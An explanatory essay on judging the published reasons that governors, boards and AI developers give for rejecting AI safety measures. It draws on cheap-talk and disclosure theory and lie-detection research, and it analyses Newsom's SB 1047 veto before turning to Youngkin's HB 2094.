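# Published reasons for rejecting AI safety measures and how to assess them

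## What a published refusal contains and what would make it sound

An AI safety measure is a rule, test, limit or disclosure intended to reduce the harm AI could do. Legislators, shareholders, researchers and AI companies have proposed many since 2023, often for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Decision-makers have frequently declined to adopt these measures, and some have put their reasons in writing, as Governor Gavin Newsom of California did in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. A published rationale is the set of reasons a decision-maker gives in public for rejecting, weakening or withdrawing a proposed measure.

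The wording of a rationale often reveals little about the thinking behind it. Officials may write "This would stifle innovation" after counting the companies a bill covers, estimating the cost of compliance and concluding that certain products would arrive late or never, but they may also write it without doing any analysis.

### Where refusals appear

How much readers can expect from a refusal depends partly on the kind of document, because the law requires far more of some authors than others.

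A governor addresses a veto message to the legislature that passed the bill. California's constitution lets the governor veto a bill by returning it "with any objections" to the house where it began. That house enters the objections in its journal and reconsiders the bill, and two-thirds of each house can override the veto. New York's governor "shall return it with his or her objections" (New York State Senate, *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*, 2014). Read literally, only New York's clause makes reasons compulsory. Neither clause requires the objections to be complete or accurate. The California State Senate prints veto messages, addressed to its members, above the question of whether the bill should become law anyway. Some messages are specific. When Newsom returned Senate Bill 76 in October 2025, he objected that it would give the state's motor vehicle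 department new duties while its funding shrank. He added that a later start date would only delay the fiscal problem, so legislators knew that postponement alone would not win his signature.

When a company's board wants shareholders to vote down a proposal that one of them has put on the ballot for the annual meeting, it writes a statement in opposition. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, sets the rules for these statements. Under the SEC's *Shareholder proposals* (2011), the company "may elect" to give reasons against the proposal and may argue from its own point of view. The SEC's *Rule 14a-8*, a later text of the same rule, keeps that wording. The rule limits the shareholder to 500 words but sets no word limit on the company's reply. A companion provision, Rule 14a-9, bans statements that are false or misleading about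 a material fact, along with omissions that make the rest misleading. A board can therefore leave out the best argument for a proposal, provided that what remains does not mislead. The company must normally send the shareholder its statement at least 30 days before filing the final version, which leaves time to report errors to the SEC. The SEC (2026) proposed in September to rescind Rule 14a-8, on the grounds that it exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. State law and company documents would then determine the role of shareholder proposals.

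AI developers explain why they weakened or dropped safety commitments in policy changelogs, the notes that accompany a new version of a frontier safety policy (a developer's published rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it requires). Since January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, has required a large frontier developer that materially changes its policy to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section doesn't specify what the justification must contain, but it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the management of that risk and compliance with the policy, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and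 they must keep the full text for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a false account of why a company dropped a commitment, since a motive is not obviously a fact about risk or compliance.

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong forum post, objected that banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk rewards silence, because a company that never discusses the risk cannot mislead anyone about it. The objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, but less for changelogs, where silence is a violation. Even there, a company's lawyers can still write a justification so bland that it is nearly useless.

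Agencies that make regulations have the most demanding duty to give reasons. California's *Government Code* requires an agency to summarise each objection or recommendation aimed at its proposal, and either explain how it changed the proposal in response or give its reasons for making no change. An agency that rejects a suggested safeguard must therefore explain why. Commenters read these responses, and so do judges if someone sues.

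Withdrawal notices and press statements may explain very little. A government or standards body issues a withdrawal notice to announce that it has dropped its own draft, and the readers are mostly the legislators, companies and campaigners who had been working on it. Duties to explain vary between institutions, and a notice can be a single line. Anyone can issue a press statement for journalists and the public, and no general rule requires it to be complete. Rules against false statements, including those in SB 53, cover some press statements, but most political argument falls outside them.

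### Stated reasons and operative reasons

The *stated reason* for a refusal is the reason given in the published text. The *operative reason* is the one that produced the decision, without which the decision would have been different. A *pretext* is a stated reason used to hide the operative reason. A stated reason is *sound* if, taken with the facts, it justifies the refusal, whatever the motive. It is *sincere* if it is the operative reason.

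These definitions are a little harder to apply when motives are mixed. A governor may think a bill is badly drafted and also want to please a donor. If either reason alone would have led to a veto, removing just one would not change the decision. It seems best to treat both as operative and to reserve "pretext" for a stated reason that played no part in the decision.

Soundness and sincerity can vary independently, which gives four combinations. The examples are invented.

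- Sound and sincere: a governor vetoes a bill requiring watermarks in AI-written text because tests show that light paraphrasing removes them, and that is why she vetoes it.
- Sound but insincere: a board opposes an audit because the auditor named in the proposal has no staff able to do the work, which is true, but the directors are really afraid of what an audit would find.
- Mistaken but sincere: a minister rejects an incident-reporting rule because he believes it covers hobbyists, having missed the clause that exempts them.
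- Neither: a company drops a testing commitment on the grounds that no usable test exists, while its engineers run one every week and the real obstacle is a launch date.

If the auditor lacks competent staff, that is true whether or not the directors fear an audit. Anyone can check whether an argument's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows without knowing who made it or why. Motive matters more when readers have to take something on trust. If the board had written that confidential engineering reviews showed an audit to be unworkable, shareholders would be relying on the directors' word, and evidence of bad faith would be a good reason to stop relying on it. Motive also helps to predict what happens next, since directors who fear an audit will probably oppose a competent auditor too. A fact's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it suggests that a stated reason is sincere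 or a pretext. The ratio is the probability of the fact if the reason is sincere divided by its probability if the reason is a pretext, so a ratio above one favours sincerity and a ratio below one favours pretext.

American courts have had to decide what to do when an official gives an insincere reason for a defensible decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary of Commerce's decision to restore a citizenship question to the census, against the Census Bureau's advice to rely on administrative records. The majority thought his choice was reasonable on the evidence. The Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people without the question and 13.8 million with it, and it could not measure which approach produced the worse errors. But the Secretary's only stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the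 data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, and the evidence in the record weighed against that explanation. He had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director, who did not know why he wanted the question, thought his own job was to "find the best rationale", and tried two other offices before the Justice Department's civil rights staff took an interest. The justices concluded that the reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back, though they did not hold that the decision itself was substantively invalid.

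Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting on this point, objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate rationale. He warned that opponents of any policy can easily allege pretext. Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, also argued that the ruling was wrong and that a sufficiently reasonable justification should stand even if it masks something else.

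For company directors the U.S. Supreme Court had drawn the line differently in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991). A bank's directors had urged minority shareholders to accept $42 a share in a merger, calling it a "high" value, although there was evidence that the bank was worth more than $60 a share as a going concern. The justices held that directors' statements of reasons are "factual in two senses": as claims that the directors act for those reasons, and as claims about the subject itself. Sincerity and the truth of the premises are separate facts, in other words, and a plaintiff can bring evidence on both. A hidden motive alone, however, creates no liability under the proxy rules. The plaintiff must also show that the directors misled shareholders about the subject, here the value of the shares. (The shareholders lost anyway, because the merger had not needed their votes.)

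The 2019 majority wanted agencies to give genuine reasons that the public could scrutinise, while the 1991 majority wanted to spare companies from lawsuits about directors' private thoughts. Both majorities had evidence that an ordinary reader of a refusal lacks. The record in the 2019 census case included more than 12,000 pages of internal material, and the majority said such an extensive record was rare. A reader who has only a veto message does better to start with whether its reasons are sound, because that depends on facts about the measure.

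### Weighing benefits against costs

Some refusals rest on law, for instance on a claim that a state has no power to act. Many others come down to a claim that the measure would cost more than it is worth. In the simplest form of the test, a measure is worth adopting when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm if nobody adopts the measure, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is the full cost of the measure, including forgone benefits. If p is disputed, C / (r × L) is the probability above which the measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost.

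A refusal can succeed by proving only that the measure would remove none of the risk, because r is then zero and so is the left side of the inequality, however terrible the harm. An official who objects only that a measure would be expensive has not given a complete argument, because the left side may be higher than C. Objecting only that the danger is remote is also incomplete, because the left side can be large even when p is low if L is enormous.

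C is hard to count properly. An article published by Columbia Law School (2023) cites a 2020 SEC estimate that processing one shareholder proposal can cost a company up to $150,000, and notes that the figure excludes the time directors and managers could have spent on other work. That correction is fair and raises C, but "up to" marks a ceiling, and the typical cost may be well below it. The other side of the inequality needs the same care, because a measure may reduce several kinds of harm and an author may have counted only one.

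The assessment also depends on whose losses are included in L. A developer that would bear all of the cost of preventing an accident but only a tenth of the damage can refuse a safeguard sincerely, and correctly by its own accounts, even though the public would gain from it. A board writing to shareholders and a governor writing for a state's residents should therefore use different values of L.

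A measure that passes the test may still be worth rejecting if a better one is available. The right comparison is between their net benefits, p × r × L − C, so a governor may properly veto a useful bill because another would remove as much risk for less money. But if nobody is going to enact the alternative, the right comparison is between the bill and doing nothing.

Delay is an alternative too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing rule costs $10 million and that a suspected danger is as likely to be real as not. The rule prevents $30 million of expected loss if the danger is real and $2 million if it isn't. Adopting the rule now is worth (0.5 × 30) + (0.5 × 2) − 10 = $6 million, so it is better than having no rule. Now suppose that a year of research would settle whether the danger is real, and that the government would then adopt the rule only if it is. If a tenth of the danger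 falls within that year, the rule still prevents $27 million afterwards, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (27 − 10) = $8.5 million and refusing for now is the better choice. If half the danger falls within the year, waiting is worth only 0.5 × (15 − 10) = $2.5 million, and refusing is a mistake. The better choice depends on how much harm can happen during the delay and how much the decision-maker will learn, so "we need more evidence" is a weak reason to refuse if nobody is collecting any.

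### What the author has to supply

An outsider can check a refusal only where its author makes a claim that could prove false. An author who objects to a measure's cost should name the provision that causes it, say who would pay and roughly how much, and describe the forgone benefits well enough for someone to look for them later. One who thinks the measure would not work should explain how the harm would occur despite it. One who prefers an alternative should name it and say who will adopt it. One who prefers to wait should specify what information is coming, by when, and what finding would change the decision. It also helps a great deal to identify the amendment that would remove the objection, because others can then make it and see what happens.

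A sound refusal does not require a full set of numbers, which may not exist for unprecedented harms. The majority in the census case accepted that the decision involved "the weighing of incommensurables under conditions of uncertainty" and asked only that the Secretary consider the evidence and explain his choice. A vaguely worded claim can also still be checked. The bank's directors argued that "high" was too indefinite to be false, and the justices answered that shareholders reasonably take such a word, in a commercial setting, to rest on facts. "Stifle" can be read the same way. A governor who uses it implies that particular developers would stop or delay particular work, and legislators can ask which developers and what work.

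## What theory and experiments say about judging stated reasons

A governor who vetoes a bill and writes that it would stifle innovation knows more than her readers about why she vetoed it, and often more about what it would have done. How much readers can learn from her stated reason depends on how far her interests differ from theirs and on what she would lose by giving that reason if it were untrue.

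### Claims that cost nothing to make

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that listeners cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models cheap talk between a sender, who has private information, and a receiver, who hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range contains the actual truth. Messages can carry more information when the two sides want similar things.

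Suppose, with invented figures, that the burden a bill would impose lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Legislators want to cut the bill back by the amount of the burden, while the governor wants to cut it by 0.1 more. Each side considers a cut that is too large as bad as one that is too small by the same amount. The governor cannot credibly give a precise figure, because if legislators believed her figures she would add 0.1 to each. She can credibly say whether the burden is light (below 0.3) or heavy (above 0.3). Legislators who hear "light" cut the bill by 0.15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "heavy" cut it by 0.65. If the burden is exactly 0.3, the governor wants a cut of 0.4, which is halfway between those two cuts, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. She prefers the result of saying "light" when the burden is below 0.3 and the result of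 saying "heavy" when it is above 0.3, so she has no reason to lie.

If the governor wanted only 0.01 more than the legislators, she could credibly distinguish seven ranges, but if she wanted 0.25 more, she could tell them nothing they would believe. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can fully reveal what she knows when her interests coincide with the listener's, while talk conveys no information when their interests are directly opposed.

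Vagueness is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, since even a fairly well-meaning governor may be unable to say anything more precise that her readers would believe. Some readers can also learn more than others from the same sentence. A trade association that shares the governor's priorities can take "stifle" more literally than a safety campaigner can. In the example, though, legislators know exactly how far the governor's wishes differ from their own, while readers of a real veto message have to guess.

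### Silence about facts that others could check

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who can keep quiet but cannot get away with lying. The seller has boxes of apples, and buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100. They know he has counted the apples, and they can count them after the sale. If a box held three apples, he would do better to write "at least three" on it than to leave it blank, so buyers assume a blank box is empty. By the same logic, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number.

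Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to reveal. Buyers adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so he reveals everything. A company that drops a safety test because it costs too much, but never publishes the cost, invites the same suspicion.

The argument assumes that the speaker cannot lie, that facts are easy to disclose and check, that the audience knows what the speaker would like them to believe, and that they can tell when the speaker is withholding something. The last assumption often fails for refusals, because outsiders may not know whether a figure exists. Suppose that half of the governors who call a bill too expensive have a cost estimate, that half of those estimates show the bill to be cheap, and that governors publish only the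 high estimates. Before a reader looks for a published estimate, the chance that a particular governor has a low one is 25%. If she has published nothing, the chance rises only to 33%, because most silent governors have no estimate. If every governor had an estimate, silence would prove that hers was low. It therefore helps to find out whether an estimate exists before inferring much from silence. Companies may also have an innocent reason for silence, such as protecting a trade secret.

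Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest he has heard. Similarly, if a governor's veto message has room for only three objections, those she left out are probably no more persuasive than the weakest of the three, unless she had a political reason to omit them.

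Third parties can't easily check many of the claims in refusals, just as they can't easily check Grossman's example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Grossman suggests that a warranty can replace proof when quality is hard to verify. A carmaker may be unable to show that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers who are offered only partial cover will suspect that the carmaker is hiding something. A governor who says which amendment would get her to sign a bill makes a similar promise, since everyone will know if she breaks it.

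*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two extremes of a continuum, and most published refusals fall somewhere between them. A board that misstates a material fact to shareholders may be breaking the proxy rules, whereas a governor who exaggerates a bill's effects risks little more than embarrassment. Readers therefore have somewhat more reason to trust the board's factual claims, though not its choice of which facts to include.

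### How far a clue should move a belief

Bayes' theorem shows how much a signature on an amended bill should change a reader's mind. The reader multiplies the odds that her stated reason is sincere by the clue's likelihood ratio:

odds of sincerity after the clue = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a governor's objection to a bill is sincere. The governor's message contains the phrase "stifle innovation". If 60% of sincere governors and 60% of insincere ones would use that phrase, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should still put the chance at 50%. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral, because it leaves every starting belief unchanged.

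Suppose legislators now remove the provision she objected to, and she signs the new bill. If 80% of sincere governors would sign it and 40% of insincere ones would, the ratio is 2. Some insincere governors would sign because a donor had lost interest or an election was close. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance she was sincere should move to 67%, and a more suspicious reader who started at 20% should move only to 33%. If she had refused to sign, the ratio would have been 20/60, or one third, and the first reader should have moved from 50% down to 25%.

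The percentages are guesses, but to make them a reader has to ask how often an insincere author would have done the same thing. Acts that hurt an author's own interests, such as a company's delaying its own product, tend to have higher ratios than phrases because insincere authors are less willing to accept that harm.

Readers can go wrong by treating related clues as independent. Suppose the governor also praises the new bill at a press conference, which governors do only for bills they have signed. Among governors who sign, 90% of the sincere ones and 75% of the insincere ones hold such an event. For a reader who already knows about the signature, the praise therefore has a ratio of 90/75 = 1.2. Multiplying this by the signature's ratio of 2 gives 2.4, and a belief of 71%. For a reader who doesn't know about the signature, the praise has a ratio of (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.75) = 2.4, because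 it also shows that the governor signed. Multiplying that ratio by 2 counts the signature twice and gives 4.8, and a belief of 83%.

### Impressions of honesty

In experiments, people have been only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, though those who watch an official explain a decision may feel that they can tell whether she means it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical experiment, 41 people judged 16 strangers, who each spoke for about 52 seconds. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%.

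Judges recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. An impression of honesty therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which would raise the probability that a speaker is honest from 50% to 54%. People with a special motive to be believed tended to look deceptive, so an official who seems uncomfortable at a press conference may just be anxious to persuade.

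Nearly all of the experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines how that choice affects the results. Trusting judges do better when most statements are truthful. At the rates above, they would be right about 60% of the time if nine statements in ten were truthful. Nobody knows what proportion of the reasons given in published refusals are truthful.

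Bond and DePaulo excluded experiments in which the judges had training, knew the speaker or used aids such as polygraphs. Someone with a veto message, the text of the bill and a record of the governor's later decisions is in a much better position than a person watching a stranger for 52 seconds. The 54% figure is a good reason to distrust impressions, but it doesn't show how well people can do with documents.

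There is little evidence about organisations. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2000 review by Mattson and colleagues of seven studies of organisational deception. Judges in those studies rated truths as more honest than lies by an average of 1.07 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 in Bond and DePaulo's own data. Two earlier reviews of other kinds of deception had produced similarly high figures, 0.86 and 1.14, which Bond and DePaulo's much larger collection did not bear out. The organisational figure may well be too high for the same reasons, so it may not show that organisations lie badly.

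### Reasons with no content

Readers may also accept a refusal merely because it has the form of an explanation, at least when little is at stake. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) provides the best-known evidence. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the experimenter said "because I'm in a rush" and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the favour was large, the figures were 24% without a reason, 42% with the rush and 24% with the empty reason. Legislators and investors usually have more at stake than the people at the copying machine, so even taken at face value the experiment suggests that they would notice an empty reason.

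The small-favour result is also shaky, because each group had only 15 or 16 people. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combined the small and large favours and found that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 11. He also pointed out that popular accounts often omit the large-favour result. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran four studies using similar methods and did not reproduce the original finding. People paid attention to content and were less willing to help someone who said "I don't want to wait" than someone who said "I feel really sick". Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the one usually attributed to them.

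*Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) found only one published direct replication, which reproduced the effect after excluding 34 of 163 participants. Two looser replications produced smaller effects. In their own trial, Heino and colleagues texted 280 Finnish vocational students daily reminders to wear an activity monitor. Half of the students received bare reminders, and the rest received reminders with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". The median student wore the monitor for 4,909 minutes with bare reminders and 4,808 minutes with reasons. The data ruled out anything more than a fairly small effect from giving reasons, although some students may not have read the messages.

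*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a paper on explanations from AI systems, describes a study closer to published refusals, in which Lee and colleagues examined decisions to remove content. Empty explanations made people perceive less bias in human moderators, but not in AI moderators. The paper also reports that people solving chess puzzles did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. An empty reason might therefore make a refusal seem fairer without helping anyone respond to it. Legislators can check for this by asking whether the stated reason identifies what to change.

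### Misleading truths and convenient beliefs

A refusal can mislead even a reader who checks every sentence and finds it true. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines *paltering* as making true statements to create a false impression. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate. He tells her that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten with the strongest credentials, so she concludes that he has other good options. A board could palter by answering an audit proposal with a list of its published safety reports, none of which covers the subject of the audit.

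Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, with more than 1,750 participants according to Time. Negotiators who paltered tended to get better terms than those who told the truth, and about the same terms as those who lied. But they were more likely than truth-tellers to end up with no deal. Negotiators who paltered considered it more ethical than lying, but the people they had misled saw little difference once they found out. Those people were especially critical of paltering in answer to a direct question. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported that 52% of the experienced negotiators surveyed on an executive course at Harvard admitted to paltering.

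One of the paltering paper's five co-authors, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of data manipulation in other papers, which she denied. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the paltering paper's data, three of her co-authors say she helped with only the second pilot study, and the fourth does not know. If the three are right, none of the six main experiments used data she collected.

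Direct questions are a partial defence. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which participants sold a computer with a faulty hard drive, and buyers who did not ask a direct question never learned about the fault. Most people become more willing to disclose a problem when asked directly, although some lie. Shareholders who receive a list of safety reports can ask the board whether any of the reports covers the subject of the proposed audit.

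Some authors mislead readers because they have first persuaded themselves. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes considerable evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A chief executive who wants to launch a product in March may honestly come to believe that a safety test due in April is unreliable. His stated reason is then sincere, and if he would have kept the test without that argument, both the argument and the launch date are operative reasons.

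Knowing that an author sincerely considers a test unreliable doesn't help much in predicting what he will do next. Evidence that the test is reliable might change his mind, or he might find a second flaw in it. Authors who reject a repaired measure may also be deceiving themselves rather than their readers. This possibility makes it more likely that a sincere author would reject a repaired measure, so a rejection is weaker evidence of pretext than it would be if every author were either candid or lying.

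### Texts with many authors

These experiments mostly study individuals speaking or deciding alone. A board's statement or a government's withdrawal notice may come out of meetings among people who want different things. Lawyers may spend weeks removing anything provably false, which probably makes paltering more common than lying. The writer may not know why others supported the decision, as was true of the policy director in the census case.

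Suppose that all nine directors of a company oppose a shareholder's proposal for an audit. Four think it would cost too much, three are afraid of what it would find, and two are following the chief executive. They publish the objection to cost because all nine are willing to sign it. Cost is a real reason, not a pretext, since it persuaded the largest group. Yet if the shareholder offers to pay for the audit, the board will still oppose it by five votes to four. An observer who saw only the two refusals might conclude that the directors had lied about the cost, even though four of them had meant what they said and changed their votes. A board or committee's rejection of a measure that has been revised to meet its stated objection is therefore weaker evidence of pretext than the same decision by a governor acting alone. A record of how each member voted would be far more informative.

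## Reading two veto messages as arguments

With only a veto message and the bill, a reader can check whether each objection is true of the bill and whether it supports a veto. Two American examples are useful because the governors rejected nearly opposite kinds of law. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated AI models by their size. In March 2025 Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed HB 2094, which would have regulated AI by its use.

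### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed most of its duties on developers of a "covered model". Until 2027, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also meant a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would reset the calculation thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

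The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included equally severe harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

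Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against intruders, be able to shut it down, and write, publish and follow a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training computation, and 30% for later violations. If the computation cost $100 million, that would be $10 million and then $30 million.

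### Newsom's three objections

Newsom (2024) objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. His description of the bill is accurate. The state agency could have lowered the threshold of 10^26 calculations but not the $100 million floor on training cost, so it could not have covered a dangerous model trained cheaply from scratch. Legislators had narrowed the bill themselves. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, could also cover models that did not pass 10^26 calculations. By the time the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed the bill in mid-2024, it contained the $100 million floor.

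If a bill misses some dangerous models, the usual remedy is to extend it or pass a second one. Newsom's point supports a veto only if the bill would have made people so careless about small models that the added danger outweighed the bill's benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that large models account for 60% of the danger and small ones for 40%, and that the bill would have removed a quarter of the danger from large models, which is 15% of the total. Complacency would then have had to make small models 37.5% more dangerous to cancel the gain. Newsom gave no reason to expect any such increase.

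He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill's requirements did not, in fact, depend on the setting. The law firm Foley & Lardner contrasted it with Colorado's approach, which regulates AI by business sector or application. But the remark about basic functions is misleading, because the developer's duties applied to the model as a whole. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill merely for doing so.

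Whether a law should consider the setting depends on the harm. A biased lending model causes harm when a lender uses it, so a rule about lending makes sense. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use the same general chatbot as a student revising for an exam, and a rule limited to high-risk environments could fail to cover that use. For most of the harms in SB 1047, ignoring the setting was reasonable.

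Newsom described the debate as a choice of whether to set a threshold based on cost and computation or to evaluate a system's "actual risks". The bill did both. A model's size determined which developers had to run tests, and its risk determined whether they could release it. A developer can estimate a model's size before training starts, when some of the precautions have to be in place, but can measure many of its dangers only later.

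Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. The bill's opening findings assert dangers without citing data, and according to Foley & Lardner the 10^26 figure simply mirrored one in an executive order by President Biden. This objection could justify postponement, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom announced work on such an analysis with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. Li had criticised the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted. But in his message Newsom gave no date for the analysis and did not say what finding would lead him to sign a similar bill.

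He also overlooked how much the state could have learned from the bill itself. It would have required developers to report incidents and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. When the agency reset the threshold, it would have had to consider how much computation went into models identified as dangerous. Signing the bill and adjusting it later would therefore have been another way to gather evidence, and the message contains no argument against doing so.

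Newsom named several alternatives: guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (a federal body), state studies of threats to critical infrastructure, and more than a dozen AI bills he had just signed. As he described them, none would have required a developer to test a frontier model before release. The federal guidance was hardly a substitute for SB 1047, since the bill required developers to consider it. Congress was not close to passing a substitute either, as KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that no congressional committee had passed anything of similar scope.

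He did not estimate the bill's cost. His only economic figure was that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gives a sense of how much the state might have at stake but not of how much of it the bill would have put at risk.

His concessions are more useful. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", wrote that developers must have safety protocols, and accepted that a California-only law "may well be warranted". He gave up two of the simplest reasons for a veto, that the danger is imaginary and that states should leave regulation to the federal government. Legislators could also hold him to these statements when they sent him SB 53 the following year.

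### Would he have signed a broader bill?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and favoured the bill, did not believe that its failure to cover small models was Newsom's real complaint. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto the bill if legislators had lowered or removed the threshold. Mowshowitz suspected that Newsom was worried about the effect on industry, had given in to lobbying or was thinking of running for president. He noted that Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect" a few weeks earlier, and took this to be a worry about small developers. He also quoted Michael Cohen, who observed that Newsom could have asked the bill's author for wider coverage at any point, or signed the bill and expanded it later.

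Mowshowitz is probably right that wider coverage would not have changed the decision. A governor who worried about curtailing innovation seems very unlikely to sign a bill that imposes the same duties on many more companies.

The best defence of Newsom is that he thought the bill fit the risk poorly, because it burdened large models that do harmless work and missed small models that might be dangerous. Lowering the threshold would have caught some of the dangerous ones, but also many more harmless ones. A governor who sincerely held this view would have vetoed the broader bill too, so predicting that Newsom would have vetoed it is not evidence that he was insincere. A better test would be whether he would sign a bill that selected models by measured danger. Mowshowitz called Newsom's preference for regulating uses wrong rather than nonsensical, and he knew of one commentator, Dean Ball, who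 thought at least some of the message was genuine.

The defence works well for what Newsom wrote about deployment, but less well for his complaint about a "false sense of security". That complaint is about missing protection, which would normally lead a governor to ask for more protection.

### Stronger objections to SB 1047

Critics of SB 1047 also raised objections about open models, liability and the early choice of a threshold. Each objection has some support in the bill's text. Newsom did not mention open models.

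The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can copy and modify it. Under SB 1047, a developer's tests had to consider what other people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. A company can monitor and block users if it keeps a model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights, so an open model would have been more likely to fail the "unreasonable risk" test than a closed model with the same abilities. Supporters could reply that the open model is more dangerous, but research and competition still suffer when developers withhold weights. However, the bill's shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. The original developer also remained responsible for any "derivative", but read literally, the definition of that term left out copies that someone had fine-tuned for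 $10 million or less.

Before the veto, the law firm Pillsbury stressed that the bill would place liability on developers. The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts would have had to interpret case by case. Courts would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies, but none of these factors was conclusive. A developer could therefore have followed a good protocol exactly and still lost in court. Ordinary negligence law creates the same uncertainty for other businesses, though they usually have more past cases to guide them.

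The early threshold is a problem because computing gets cheaper. If $100 million buys exactly 10^26 calculations and the price then halves, a developer can use up to 2 × 10^26 before the bill applies. Coverage would therefore have shrunk as prices fell. This supports Newsom's demand that regulation "keep pace with the technology", and legislators could have fixed the problem by letting the agency change the dollar floor as well.

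Newsom may well have left out the objections about liability and open models for political reasons, not because he thought them weak. He was promising to protect the public, so he may not have wanted to repeat developers' complaints about being sued.

### Youngkin's veto of HB 2094

HB 2094 was the kind of law Newsom seemed to prefer. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it covered AI used for important decisions in education, employment, financial services, health care and legal services. Developers would have had to disclose their systems' risks and limits and try to prevent discrimination. Organisations using the systems would have had to have a risk management plan or follow frameworks supported by industry.

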